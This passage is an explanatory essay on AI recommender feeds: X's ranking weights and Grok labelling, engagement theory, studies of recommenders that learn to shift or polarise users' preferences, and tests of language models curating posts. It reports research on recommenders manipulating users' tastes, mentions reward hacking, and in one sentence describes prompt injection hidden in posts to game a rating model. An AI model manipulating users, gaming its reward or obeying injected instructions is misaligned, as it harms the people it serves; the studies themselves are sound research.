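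The ranker's output is also about behaviour. The May documentation lists 15 predictions: that the user will like, reply to, repost, quote, click on, share or linger on the post, open the author's profile, watch the video, expand the photo, follow the author, mark the post as uninteresting, block or mute the author, or report the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, counts about 60. The May list does not include whether a post is accurate or whether the user will be glad to have seen it, though X could in principle predict either.

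### Grox, the part that reads

In May, X added Grox, the separate service that reads posts on the platform, to its public code. Grox sends posts to Grok and stores the answers. X's public code includes classifiers for spam, rule-breaking posts and subject categories, as well as tools that transcribe speech and analyse images and video.

In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the developer Mehmet Aras found that Grok's output for a post includes a description, tags, topics, a quality score, a "slop score" and a score related to minors. A separate scorer rates replies from 0 to 3, taking the surrounding conversation into account. Aras could not find the prompts Grok uses to judge quality or slop, or any code showing where most of these scores go.

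Musk partly fulfilled his promise. A Grok model reads posts on X, but the code doesn't show that it reads all of them, and one spam classifier covers only accounts with few followers. The model's answers could also affect what people see without passing through the ranker. For example, the May release added a source of candidates based on topics, and Grox assigns topics.

The best-documented route is filtering. After ranking, a visibility system decides whether to show a post, put a warning in front of it or drop it, based on labels such as spam, malicious links, sexual content, graphic violence and abuse. The rules are much stricter for users who don't follow the author, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that don't apply to followers. Some spam labels are "high recall", which means X tuned the classifier to catch as much spam as possible and accepted more false alarms. A post with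 such a label can still reach the author's followers but drops out of everyone else's recommendations.

A content model can therefore have a large effect on what people see even if it contributes nothing to the score. A wrongly labelled post loses all its recommended audience at once, however well the ranker predicts it would do. X now lets some users download a monthly summary of the labels on their account and posts, which should make some of these errors visible.

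The ranker also gets feedback that the filter lacks. When the ranker overestimates a post, users ignore it, and the next round of training includes that response. But strangers can't react to a good post that the filter drops, so the feed's own records contain no sign of the mistake.

### What X rewards

Before August, outsiders knew which actions X counted but not how much weight each one carried. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the newly published weights. X has kept adjusting them. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Peter Mick, who goes through each release with the AI model Claude, gives these values for early December.

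| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

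In August, an ordinary reply had a weight of 5, ten times that of a like. The ratio was much larger in the formula Twitter published in 2023.

The negative numbers caused some confusion. Dividing 234 by 0.5 gives 468, and people began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. But the weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will act, and have nothing to do with how many people have already done so. X added a note to this effect the day after the release. According to Antipov, the note puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of the probability of a like. Take a viewer with a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it:

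like: 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0100

report: −234 × 0.00002 = −0.0047

For an average post, then, the risk of a report takes away less than half of what the chance of a like adds.

X also scores a post on how long it expects the user to look at it. It adds 0.004 for each expected second and gives no weight to whether the user lingers at all. The weight per second is small next to the 20 for a copied link, but if the prediction is in plain seconds, ten expected seconds add as much as an 8% chance of a like, and likes are rare. Twitter's 2023 formula appeared to leave this signal out, which Narayanan had welcomed.

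In October 2026 Musk announced two further changes to the algorithm. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide) described them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. But the score Mick describes in December is still a sum of predicted user actions, including likes and replies.

### A label that can cancel a reply

In late November, X's code changed so that Grok labels posts that seem designed to make people reply, share or click, such as "like if you agree" posts. According to X's description, which Mick quotes, "predicted replies are not counted" when the system ranks a post with the reply label. The labels for shares and clicks work the same way.

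Suppose someone who follows you, and whom you follow back, posts something that you have a 10% chance of liking and a 4% chance of replying to. With December's weights:

without the label: 0.708 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.04 = 0.87

with the label: 0.708 × 0.10 = 0.07

The post loses more than nine-tenths of its score on those two actions, so a model's analysis of the content directly changes what the feed rewards. Users are just as likely to reply as before, but X has decided that replies to bait shouldn't count. A system that records only behaviour would struggle to make this distinction, because it logs coaxed replies the same way as replies people wanted to write.

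X may not be using the labels in ranking yet. It added them on 19 November, switched off. By early December, the code looked them up for the top 200 candidates each time it built a feed, but the last switch, inside the ranking itself, is not public. Mick guesses that it is on, because X would hardly look up labels for 200 candidates per feed only to ignore them. That seems plausible, though engineers also run new features silently for a while to check that they work.

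The published code as a whole has the same limit. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists Grox's prompts, the trained weights of the live Phoenix model and several severity thresholds among X's omissions. In July, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without such a check, the code is good evidence of how X's engineers designed the feed but weaker evidence of what any user sees. Researchers had already made similar complaints about the January release, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

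### Fresh posts, small accounts and narrow interests

Advocates of content-reading recommenders usually promise newer posts, a chance for unknown accounts, and better matches for unusual tastes. Instagram's figure makes the evidence strongest for newer posts. X also favours recent posts, but largely through simpler means. Its ranker takes a post's age as an input, and several of its sources discard old posts.

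X has an explicit rule for promoting posts from little-known accounts. In August it covered posts that were less than a day old, had fewer than 1,000 impressions and came from authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. The system could lift one such post to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed of 35. By December the follower limit had risen to 50,000, and X showed these posts only to people who read the language they were written in. The rule requires no understanding of a post's content beyond its language. According to Mick, early likes help determine which new post is promoted.

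The rule is also modest, since someone who closes the app after ten posts won't reach the slot. Other parts of the formula favor accounts the user already follows. For example, X multiplies the score of any post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75. The code doesn't show the net effect, which depends on the posts available and the probabilities the live model assigns. YouTube's engineers did report an outcome, that their new retrieval model recommended a much wider range of videos. But those videos may not come from a wider range of creators, and the result covers only one stage of the system.

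Better matching for narrow interests is the least well documented. A direct test would measure whether people with unusual hobbies now see more about those hobbies, and whether they are pleased. Meta instead infers better matching from reshares and time spent. It also lets people describe in words what they want to see, on Instagram's "Your Algo" page. That may well help with niche interests, but the feed is then responding to an instruction rather than inferring a taste.

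Meta's reported double-digit rise in total time on Instagram over a year reflects everything that changed that year, including new users and new features. Li attributed most of the rise to better recommendations, and Meta's internal tests may support that, but a comparison with the previous year can't show it. The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from models reading posts rather than from longer user histories and faster servers.

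The 0.15% rise in sessions is an average, so it does not show how the increase was distributed. Everyone may be opening Instagram very slightly more often, or people who account for 1% of all sessions may be opening it 15% more often while everyone else's use is unchanged. The second case would be much worse if those people were already trying to cut down.

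## Theory: what knowledge of content does to an engagement-driven feed

Usage figures can't show whether a feed has become better at serving people or only better at keeping them on the app. Theory can't show this either, but it can explain when each would happen and what changes when a model reads the posts.

The case for concern has three premises:

1. Engagement is an imperfect proxy for benefit. People watch things they later wish they hadn't.
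2. The better a recommender predicts engagement, the more it will find posts that hold people without doing them any good.
3. A model that can identify why a video appeals to someone can match videos to that person's weak moments, such as a quarrel for someone who is tired and can't sleep.

If all three premises hold, a better grasp of content makes an engagement-driven feed worse for its users, even though its predictions have improved. The first premise is hard to dispute, and YouTube encountered this problem with clicks and again with watch time. The second is less certain, because a better predictor also finds more posts that people both watch and value, such as a repair guide for someone with a dripping tap. Which effect is larger depends on the videos and the viewer.

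### When a longer session is a worse one

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

Their model splits each user in two. "System 1" is impulsive, and if a video appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. "System 2" is reflective, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. System 2 decides whether to open the app, and whether to leave it whenever system 1 isn't hooked. Three properties of the videos matter:

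- moreishness, *p*: the probability that a video hooks system 1
- span, *q*: the probability, after each video, that system 2 still wants another
- value, *v*: what an average video is worth to system 2 while it is still interested

Watching each video also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. System 2 benefits from the first 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. It is then satiated and gains nothing from more videos, but the user keeps watching for as long as each one appeals to system 1. This adds another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average.

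expected videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.8, so the user wants five videos on average.

| Moreishness | Videos watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (the user stops opening the app) | 0 |

A platform that adjusts moreishness to get the longest sessions will settle at sessions of 7.5 videos, where the user gets nothing out of the visit. If it raises moreishness slightly further, the user quits, so engagement climbs steadily and then falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the user ends up with nothing whenever moreishness is the only thing the platform can change.

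The platform could not detect the problem from session lengths alone. If it had instead raised the span to 0.867 by finding videos that stay worthwhile for longer, people would also have watched 7.5 videos, and the benefit would have been 3.75.

The platform in the model tries to make its users happy, but the result still occurs because the platform assumes that people want whatever they watch. Even a simple system that predicts one video at a time, without planning ahead, can cause the problem if someone tunes it for longer sessions.

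By the same mathematics, maximizing engagement can also be good for users. If no video is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, the feed that people watch most is close to the best one for them. Moreish videos may also be more enjoyable, so that watching and benefit rise together up to a point. However, people can watch too much even without impulsiveness, for example when a long series of instructional videos keeps them watching although one short video would have solved their problem.

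In this model, the platform selects on whatever features of posts it can detect, without knowing how they relate to moreishness or value. A recommender that reads content can detect many more features than a cruder system. It can adjust not just the number of car videos it shows, but also how many posts on any topic contain raised voices or an unresolved argument. If those features hook people and the objective is session length, the feed will reach the bad outcomes in the table sooner.

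But the same features could help a company find out which videos keep people watching longer than they intended. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had meant to stay, or inserting break reminders and counting how many people leave at once. A company could also switch on autoplay and see which videos gain most from it. If celebrity gossip gains much more than science, gossip is probably more moreish. A content model could then apply that finding to a video that nobody has watched yet.

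In the model, System 2 decides whether to open the app, so more visits are a better sign than longer ones. By that reasoning, Meta's 0.15% rise in Instagram sessions is mildly reassuring. However, the model leaves out habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues say may play a major role in overconsumption.

A feed that uses only behaviour can already match videos to a viewer's weak moments, because viewing records show, for example, that someone watches quarrels after midnight. In the engineering tests, content information helped most with new videos and added little for those with long histories. The danger specific to understanding content is therefore mainly speed, because a video of a new quarrel can reach a susceptible viewer within minutes, before anyone else has reacted to it. This matters most on a feed full of new posts, as Instagram's now is.

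### Changing the user

A feed can also gain engagement by changing the user's tastes, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies cases where a learning system changes the data it learns from. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, but its score also rises if its readers become more predictable or the unpredictable ones leave. The recommender can cause these changes without anyone intending it, though only some training methods reward it for doing so.

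The researchers tested this with a small game in which a program chooses between two moves each round. One move loses half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. A program whose training counts only the current round should avoid that move, and simple programs almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many programs now chose the move with the delayed gain, although their own training still counted only the current round. One standard learning method did so in three of five runs even without the outer loop. So training a system on immediate results does not guarantee that it will ignore later ones.

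Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender whose readers become more interested in whatever topic they see at the top. The outer loop made predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests more. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with the outer loop changed interests more only when they were right more than 60% of the time. This fits the fear that stronger predictors change people more, but the result comes from a single artificial environment.

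Companies already run something like that outer loop when they test several versions of a feed on different users and keep the one with the most engagement. They could end up keeping a version that happened to make its users easier to keep engaged, even if it was trained only to increase engagement with the next video.

A recommender that plans ahead can also exploit its effect on what users like. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examine recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long series of recommendations. By their definition, a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it would have learned to choose differently in a world where its recommendations had no effect on what users like.

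Their program showed each simulated user 30 political posts, choosing each one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other. The researchers also assumed, loosely based on studies of polarisation, that posts from the other side made users more likely to click on posts from their own.

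A recommender that counted only the next click would show this user only left-wing posts. Showing a right-wing post instead reduces expected clicks on that post by 0.3, but total expected clicks still rise if it raises the chance of a click on each of the next 15 left-wing posts by more than 0.02.

The program learned to exploit this. In roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it identified which way a user leaned, and in the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposite side. After that, it showed the user, who was now more partisan, the posts they wanted. It showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, posts that matched their existing tastes. A cruder program, which recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned similar rewards. Tampering was therefore hardly necessary for engagement, yet the original program learned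 to do it each time the researchers retrained it.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) directly compared planning with one-step prediction. They scored the items that simulated users chose by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. Some versions of the recommender were trained on all three scores, which penalized them for pulling users away from their original tastes or the random-feed tastes.

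| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, trained on all three | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, trained on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but by the end users were choosing things that had no value to them by their original tastes. The one-step recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less. Planning was not the problem, since it also produced the best total once the objective counted the change in users.

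Carroll and colleagues designed the environment to reward changing people, and they don't claim that the results carry over to real users. Their use of a random feed as the baseline is also debatable. If someone discovered an interest in plumbing through a recommendation and was glad of it, that would count as a deviation. The researchers accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

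Only deliberate-looking sequences like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans found need a system that learns over many steps. Smaller shifts in taste can come from one-step prediction, and the moreishness problem doesn't require tastes to change. We can't tell whether a platform's system learns over many steps just from knowing that it uses reinforcement learning. Kuaishou's OneRec uses it, but the reward its engineers describe scores each proposed video separately, which differs from planning what to show a user over the next month. However, in 2022 Carroll and colleagues described training for long-term engagement as a growing trend.

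None of these simulations includes a model that reads posts. In the political simulation, the program had three sources with a consistent slant, but a feed of millions of separate videos has no such categories. Content-based codes could plausibly supply them by grouping similar videos, which would make it easier for a planning system to learn what kind of video changes people, though these simulations don't test this.

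### Adding a value to the score

The case in favour of content reading starts from the same two videos. A behaviour-only feed cannot act on the fact that one is a repair guide and the other a quarrel. A model that reads posts can give each a value score, say +0.5 for the guide and −0.5 for the quarrel, and the company can add that to the usual weighted sum of predicted actions:

score = predicted engagement + λ × value

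The number λ (lambda) sets how much value counts against engagement.

| λ | Repair guide | Filmed quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| 0.36 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.46 |

The guide ranks first once λ exceeds 0.36, which is the difference in engagement (0.36) divided by the difference in value (1). Predicted engagement in the top slot then falls by 21%, from 1.71 to 1.35. Field experiments have tested rankings of this kind.

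*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used...* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) gives the philosophical argument for such a term. Behaviour reveals what people choose from the options they have, but it is a poor guide to their considered preferences, meaning what they would choose with good information, better options and enough self-control. Some values barely show up in behaviour. For example, someone may want a public sphere that supports democratic debate, but they have no button to click that would record this.

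A platform can apply values other than engagement without analysing content. YouTube predicts star ratings from surveys, and X's Community Notes selects corrections partly by whether people with different politics approve of them. But these methods need people to react first, and they measure only what the platform asks about. To assess a post that is a minute old, or a quality that nobody rates, the platform has to analyse the post itself.

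Vendrov and Nixon make the broader case in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay for effective altruists, who look for the most cost-effective ways to do good. They want recommenders to serve what people would choose with more information and more time to think. For example, someone could tell the feed that they want to get fit, and it would show slightly more videos that help. They estimate that people spend about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year. If poor alignment makes that time 1% worse, the annual loss is equivalent to a million years of healthy life. Vendrov has "very low confidence" in the numbers.

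Vendrov and Nixon's main argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Aligning AGI, like aligning recommenders, would require learning human values from language and resisting manipulation, and recommenders offer quick feedback on both from billions of people. A critic replied in the comments that anyone worried about AGI should work on it directly, and that without a clear problem to fix, nobody can tell whether a change to a feed will help or harm. In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was weak, but said their main argument didn't depend on it.

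The larger weakness in the positive case is that a company that can tell the guide from the quarrel may have no motive to act on the difference, and may still set λ at zero. Lazar and colleagues expect language models inside the big platforms to serve the platforms' incentives, so they propose agents that work for the user. These agents would gather posts from many sites and rank them by the user's stated goals. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls them "Attention Guardians" and argues that they could work without behavioural data.

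YouTube's codes predicted what people watched next more accurately when they included data on which videos people watch together. This seems to count against that last claim, but predicting what people will watch is the goal that Lazar and colleagues want to replace. Access is a more serious obstacle, because Lazar expects the major platforms to block such agents from browsing on a user's behalf.

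### Who sets λ and the values

At present the company sets λ, and the effect of λ depends on the engagement weights. If a share is weighted at 30 instead of 5, the quarrel's lead in the example grows from 0.36 to 1.36, and λ has to exceed 1.36 for the guide to rank above it. A company could set λ at 0.1 and truthfully announce that its feed takes values into account, even though the quarrel would still rank well above the guide.

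The value scores matter just as much. Suppose the quarrel shows a driver confronting a parking firm that cheats its customers, and a reviewer rates it +0.1 instead of −0.5. λ then has to exceed 0.9 for the guide to rank above the quarrel. Vendrov and Nixon worry about cases like this, in which a feed that dampens anger could bury justified anger, such as anger over the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. They also point out that a company able to reduce anger in a feed can increase it. With λ at −0.5 and the quarrel's original rating of −0.5, the quarrel outscores the guide by 1.96 to 1.10.

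In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2023), Stray, Halevy and colleagues tried to work out which values a recommender should serve. The team came from universities, the BBC and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. They combined earlier lists with the results of a workshop to produce a list of 32 values, from mental health and entertainment to accuracy, tradition and duty. Almost everyone at the workshop was based in the United States, so the team added sources from other traditions, including African philosophy.

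The list doesn't rank the values, and many of them conflict. Free expression can make others feel unsafe, and what is good for each user may be bad for society. Stray and colleagues ask "valuable to whom?", since a feed affects creators and people who never use it as well as its users. Combining the values into a single score hides these conflicts.

That number is also a proxy, so the argument against engagement applies to it too. The critic of Vendrov and Nixon imagined a company training a model on thousands of people's considered judgments. The model might give high scores to harmful posts unlike any in its training data. Or the judges might disapprove of mindless fun, and the feed would become useless to people who want some. Creators would also try to raise their scores. They could even hide instructions to the rating model in a post, an attack known as prompt injection. Lazar and colleagues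 say no current language model is immune to it. A λ large enough to change the feed much therefore also makes it depend heavily on a score that people will try to game.

### Letting people ask in words

Users could set the values themselves. Vendrov and Nixon, as well as Lazar and colleagues, favour feeds that people can instruct in plain language. Those instructions would be a far better guide to users' wishes than a record of which posts they paused on.

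But people may ask for divisive material. In the critic's example, someone convinced that a rival group behaves terribly asks for more examples but never for evidence on the other side, and polarisation ends up worse than under the old algorithm. A feed that reads content would meet that request much better than one that relies only on user behaviour.

Lazar and colleagues think such fears are exaggerated. They argue that people can already shut themselves in a bubble but mostly don't, and that users can ask an agent for variety as easily as for anything else. The first argument is reasonable, although making something easier often makes it more common. The second applies only to users who ask for variety. If the platform adds variety against a user's wishes, it is again deciding what is good for them.

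A recommender may sometimes be right to withhold what a user asks for. Stray and colleagues raise the case of someone whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder and who asks for dieting videos. They consider whether the recommender should refuse if research shows that such videos harm people with the disorder, but leave the question open. Refusing requires the platform to infer an illness that the person may not have disclosed, which conflicts with privacy, another value on their list.

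What people say they want can also reflect wishful thinking. A Netflix employee who works on its recommender commented on Vendrov and Nixon's essay that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. The employee didn't know what to conclude if the service followed what people say and more of them cancelled. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 makes the decision to subscribe, so cancellations would be evidence against recommending the documentaries.

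### When supply has no limit

An engagement-driven feed can now choose only among existing videos. Creators guess what people like, and algorithms rank the results. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, calling this arrangement "a very, very poor optimizer". With generated video, he suggests, a company could adjust the video itself to raise engagement, or even to widen the viewer's pupils. The article describes a hypothetical future in which teenagers watch for 12 hours a day instead of three.

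In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, human supply limits which combinations of moreishness and value are available. Generated content could fill the gaps, which is a real change, but other limits remain. Nobody has a formula for a viewer's reaction, so the generator has to be optimized for a model's prediction of it, and such predictions have flaws, as the reward hacking in OneRec showed. Human supply is also less of a limit than it sounds on platforms that already hold billions of videos.

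Another limit in the model is that people stop opening the app once its videos become too moreish. A generator tuned for engagement would therefore stay just short of that point, leaving users with almost no benefit. This limit protects people only if they can still decide to stay away, which is doubtful for anyone with a strong habit.

Generating content could also help people, for instance by producing a repair guide for a model of tap that nobody has filmed. With engagement as its objective, the system would make that guide only if it predicted that the guide would hold the viewer's attention better than another quarrel.

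## Simulation tests: how language models choose when they curate

In the examples above, a model scores each post and the company decides how much the score counts. But the model may bias the ranking in ways nobody asked for. Researchers test for this by giving a language model a list of posts and an instruction, then comparing the posts it picks with those it doesn't.

Simulation tests show what a particular model tends to choose under a particular instruction, which matters for any feed that uses a language model to choose posts. Nobody uses the resulting feed, so the tests can't show how a ranking affects people. They also provide little evidence about a ranker trained on behaviour, such as X's, which never receives a post's text.

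### Three models, six instructions

Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 5,000 posts each from X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model received 100 random posts, cut to 200 characters, and returned its top ten. It had no like counts, no author names and no information about a reader. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of model, platform and instruction, or 5,400 in all. Only the opening line of the instruction changed:

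- **neutral:** "Rank these posts"
- **general:** pick what would most interest a general audience
- **popular:** pick what would go viral
- **engaging:** pick what would get the most likes, shares and comments
- **informative:** pick what is most informative and educational
- **controversial:** pick what is thought-provoking or would start a debate

Some preferences held across all three models, while others depended heavily on the instruction. The table shows the difference between the average score of the chosen posts and that of the whole pool. Polarisation and toxicity are scored from 0 to 1, and sentiment from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

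| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation, all instructions | +0.127 | +0.134 | +0.134 |
| Toxicity, "engaging" | +0.138 | +0.120 | +0.028 |
| Toxicity, "informative" | −0.103 | −0.101 | −0.055 |
| Sentiment, "engaging" | −0.153 | −0.134 | −0.027 |

The pools had an average toxicity of about 0.13, so Claude's picks were roughly twice as toxic as the pool when the goal was engagement and far less toxic when the goal was to inform. The preference for polarising posts was strongest under "controversial" (+0.231) and second strongest when the instruction was only to rank the posts (+0.208), so leaving out the goal doesn't produce a neutral feed.

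However, the polarisation score may mostly measure subject matter. The same classifier rated both polarisation and topic, and the two results are very close. Average polarisation was 0.45 on X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, while news and social issues made up 45%, 78% and 82% of the posts. On X, the "controversial" instruction raised polarisation by 0.41 and the share of news by 42 percentage points. The models clearly preferred posts about public affairs to posts about daily life, but it is less clear that they preferred an angry post about an election to a calm one.

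The effects are also modest for any single post. Polarisation had the strongest link to a model's choices, but it explained only 5.5% of the variation in them.

Pagan and colleagues attribute these preferences to what the models learned in pre-training on huge amounts of text and in the later training that shapes their behaviour. That is plausible, since the models had only the posts to go on, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages. It also can't distinguish a bias from a correct guess. If toxic posts do get more replies, a model that picks them when told to choose "engaging" posts has followed the instruction.

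### Whose posts get picked

On X, the researchers also had two small language models infer each author's politics from the author's profile and posts. Left-leaning authors wrote 18% of the posts in the pool and about 27% of those the curating models picked. Right-leaning authors wrote 43% of the pool and 39% of the picks. By these averages, right-leaning authors still had the larger share of the picks, although the paper describes the result as inverting the pool's political make-up.

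The political balance also depended on the instruction. "Controversial" raised the left-leaning share by 16.7 percentage points, "popular" barely changed it, and "engaging" slightly raised the right-leaning share. The estimates rest on only 279 authors, and the politics of more than a third of the posts' authors remained unknown.

In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) repeated their test with better data, using 10,000 posts by 1,000 survey respondents who had reported their own politics, age and other characteristics. The models favored authors at both ends of the political spectrum. Left-leaning authors' share was 3.8 points higher among the posts the models picked than among those they passed over, and right-leaning authors' share was 2.6 points higher, while centrists' share was 4.9 points lower. This qualifies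 the earlier finding of a simple tilt to the left, although only the left's advantage remained when the researchers controlled for the content of the posts.

These gaps appeared even when the models weren't told who the authors were, and telling them the authors' characteristics changed little. Authors aged 65 and over, for example, gained 3.5 points. News and social issues made up 49% of their posts, against 15% for authors aged 18 to 24, so a model that favours news will also favour older authors. Controlling for topic, length, tone and similar features shrank the typical demographic gap by about a third, so much of the difference comes from unmeasured features of the text.

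Adding engagement data generally widened the gaps. With text alone, the chosen posts averaged 2.8 likes and came from accounts averaging 57,000 followers. When the models also had each post's likes and retweets, the averages rose to 7.8 likes and 116,000 followers. A few very large accounts pull up the follower averages, but the increase is clear. A recommender that reads content can still give already popular posts their old advantage if it also receives popularity data.

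### Re-ranking YouTube's sidebar

Neither of these audits included a reader, whereas a real feed adapts to its reader. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) started from the YouTube histories of American adults whose desktop browsing the measurement company Nielsen recorded in 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts had replayed those histories and saved the 30 videos that YouTube suggested after each one. The researchers gave a language model summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched and of the 30 suggestions, and asked it to rank the suggestions. They kept only sessions with a lot of political or social content.

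They compared four rankings of the same 30 videos:

- YouTube's own order
- an embedding ranking, which puts the videos most similar to the person's history first
- a language model with a plain prompt, which asks it to match the person's recent history
- a language model with a constrained prompt, which also asks for a range of political views and tells it not to promote conspiratorial or extremist videos

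The main results cover 5,965 right-leaning sessions from 76 people, because the data contained few left-leaning sessions and little extreme content from the left. Each number below is the probability that a video of the given kind ranks above one of another kind, so 0.50 means the ranking favors neither kind.

| Ranking | Extreme or conspiratorial | Same political side | Same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
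| YouTube | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Embedding | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Plain prompt, GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Plain prompt, Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Constrained prompt, GPT-4o mini | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Constrained prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Constrained prompt, Qwen3.8 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

With the plain prompt, all three models matched people's interests better than YouTube's order did, and all three moved videos from the person's own political side up the list. Two of them, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.8, also moved up extreme and conspiratorial videos. These videos made up 20% of the top five in YouTube's order and 35% with either model, when higher positions are given more weight.

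GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear increase. It also declined 590 of 600 explicit requests to favour the user's political side, so built-in restrictions may explain the difference. The June abstract of *LLM-Assisted Reranking* reported the increase without this exception, which appeared when the researchers added newer models.

The embedding ranking, which uses no instructions and ranks videos only by similarity to people's histories, raised extreme videos more than any of the language models did. The risk therefore seems to come from matching people's histories closely, whichever kind of model is used. YouTube's order hardly tracked the content of those histories, presumably because it relies on other signals.

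GPT-4o mini labeled videos as extreme or conspiratorial, but 38% of the videos it flagged were false alarms when the researchers checked them against human judgments. The human annotators agreed with each other only moderately. These errors make the exact percentages unreliable, though they don't obviously explain why the same labels become more common under one prompt and less common under another.

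### The prompt as a choice of values

Changing a few sentences of the plain prompt reversed the result. With the constrained prompt, extreme videos filled 10% to 15% of the top five, a smaller share than in YouTube's own order. Ranking by embeddings has no comparable place to add such a request.

The constrained rankings lost most of the plain prompt's improvement in relevance. Ghasemian and colleagues stress that these rankings still did at least as well as YouTube's, but their main measure of relevance is whether a ranking favours videos similar to the one the person watched next, which YouTube doesn't aim for. In 106 sessions, the video the person watched next was among the 30 suggestions. YouTube's order ranked it above a random alternative 70% of the time, the plain prompt 72% and the constrained prompt 59%. This comparison is weak because the sessions come from only 18 people and YouTube's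 own order may have influenced what they watched, but it is a reason to doubt that the constrained rankings were as relevant as YouTube's.

The prompt serves the same purpose as λ in the earlier formula, but less precisely. The constrained prompt tells the model to diversify only across "legitimate and fact-based viewpoints" without defining "legitimate", so the definition depends on the model's training. Given the same prompt, GPT-4o mini moved extreme videos down slightly, while GPT-5.6 Sol moved them down very far. A company could therefore change the values built into its feed by upgrading its model, without editing the prompt.

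### Topic or political side

In real viewing histories, topic and politics are usually correlated. If someone watches conservative videos about immigration, other videos on the subject often lean the same way, so it is hard to tell whether a model is matching topic or politics. Ghasemian and colleagues used invented histories to separate the two.

Suppose a viewer has watched only strongly anti-abortion videos, and the recommender must rank pro-choice videos and conservative videos about immigration and elections. The pro-choice videos come first if it matches by topic and last if it matches by politics.

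The models prioritised topic over political side on abortion and immigration. With the plain prompt, every model ranked videos on the viewer's topic above the others at least 71% of the time, although those videos took the opposing side. On elections, the models mostly favoured the viewer's side. All three did so for right-wing histories. For left-wing histories, GPT-4o mini also favoured the viewer's side, but GPT-5.6 Sol still put topic first and Qwen3.8 showed no clear preference.

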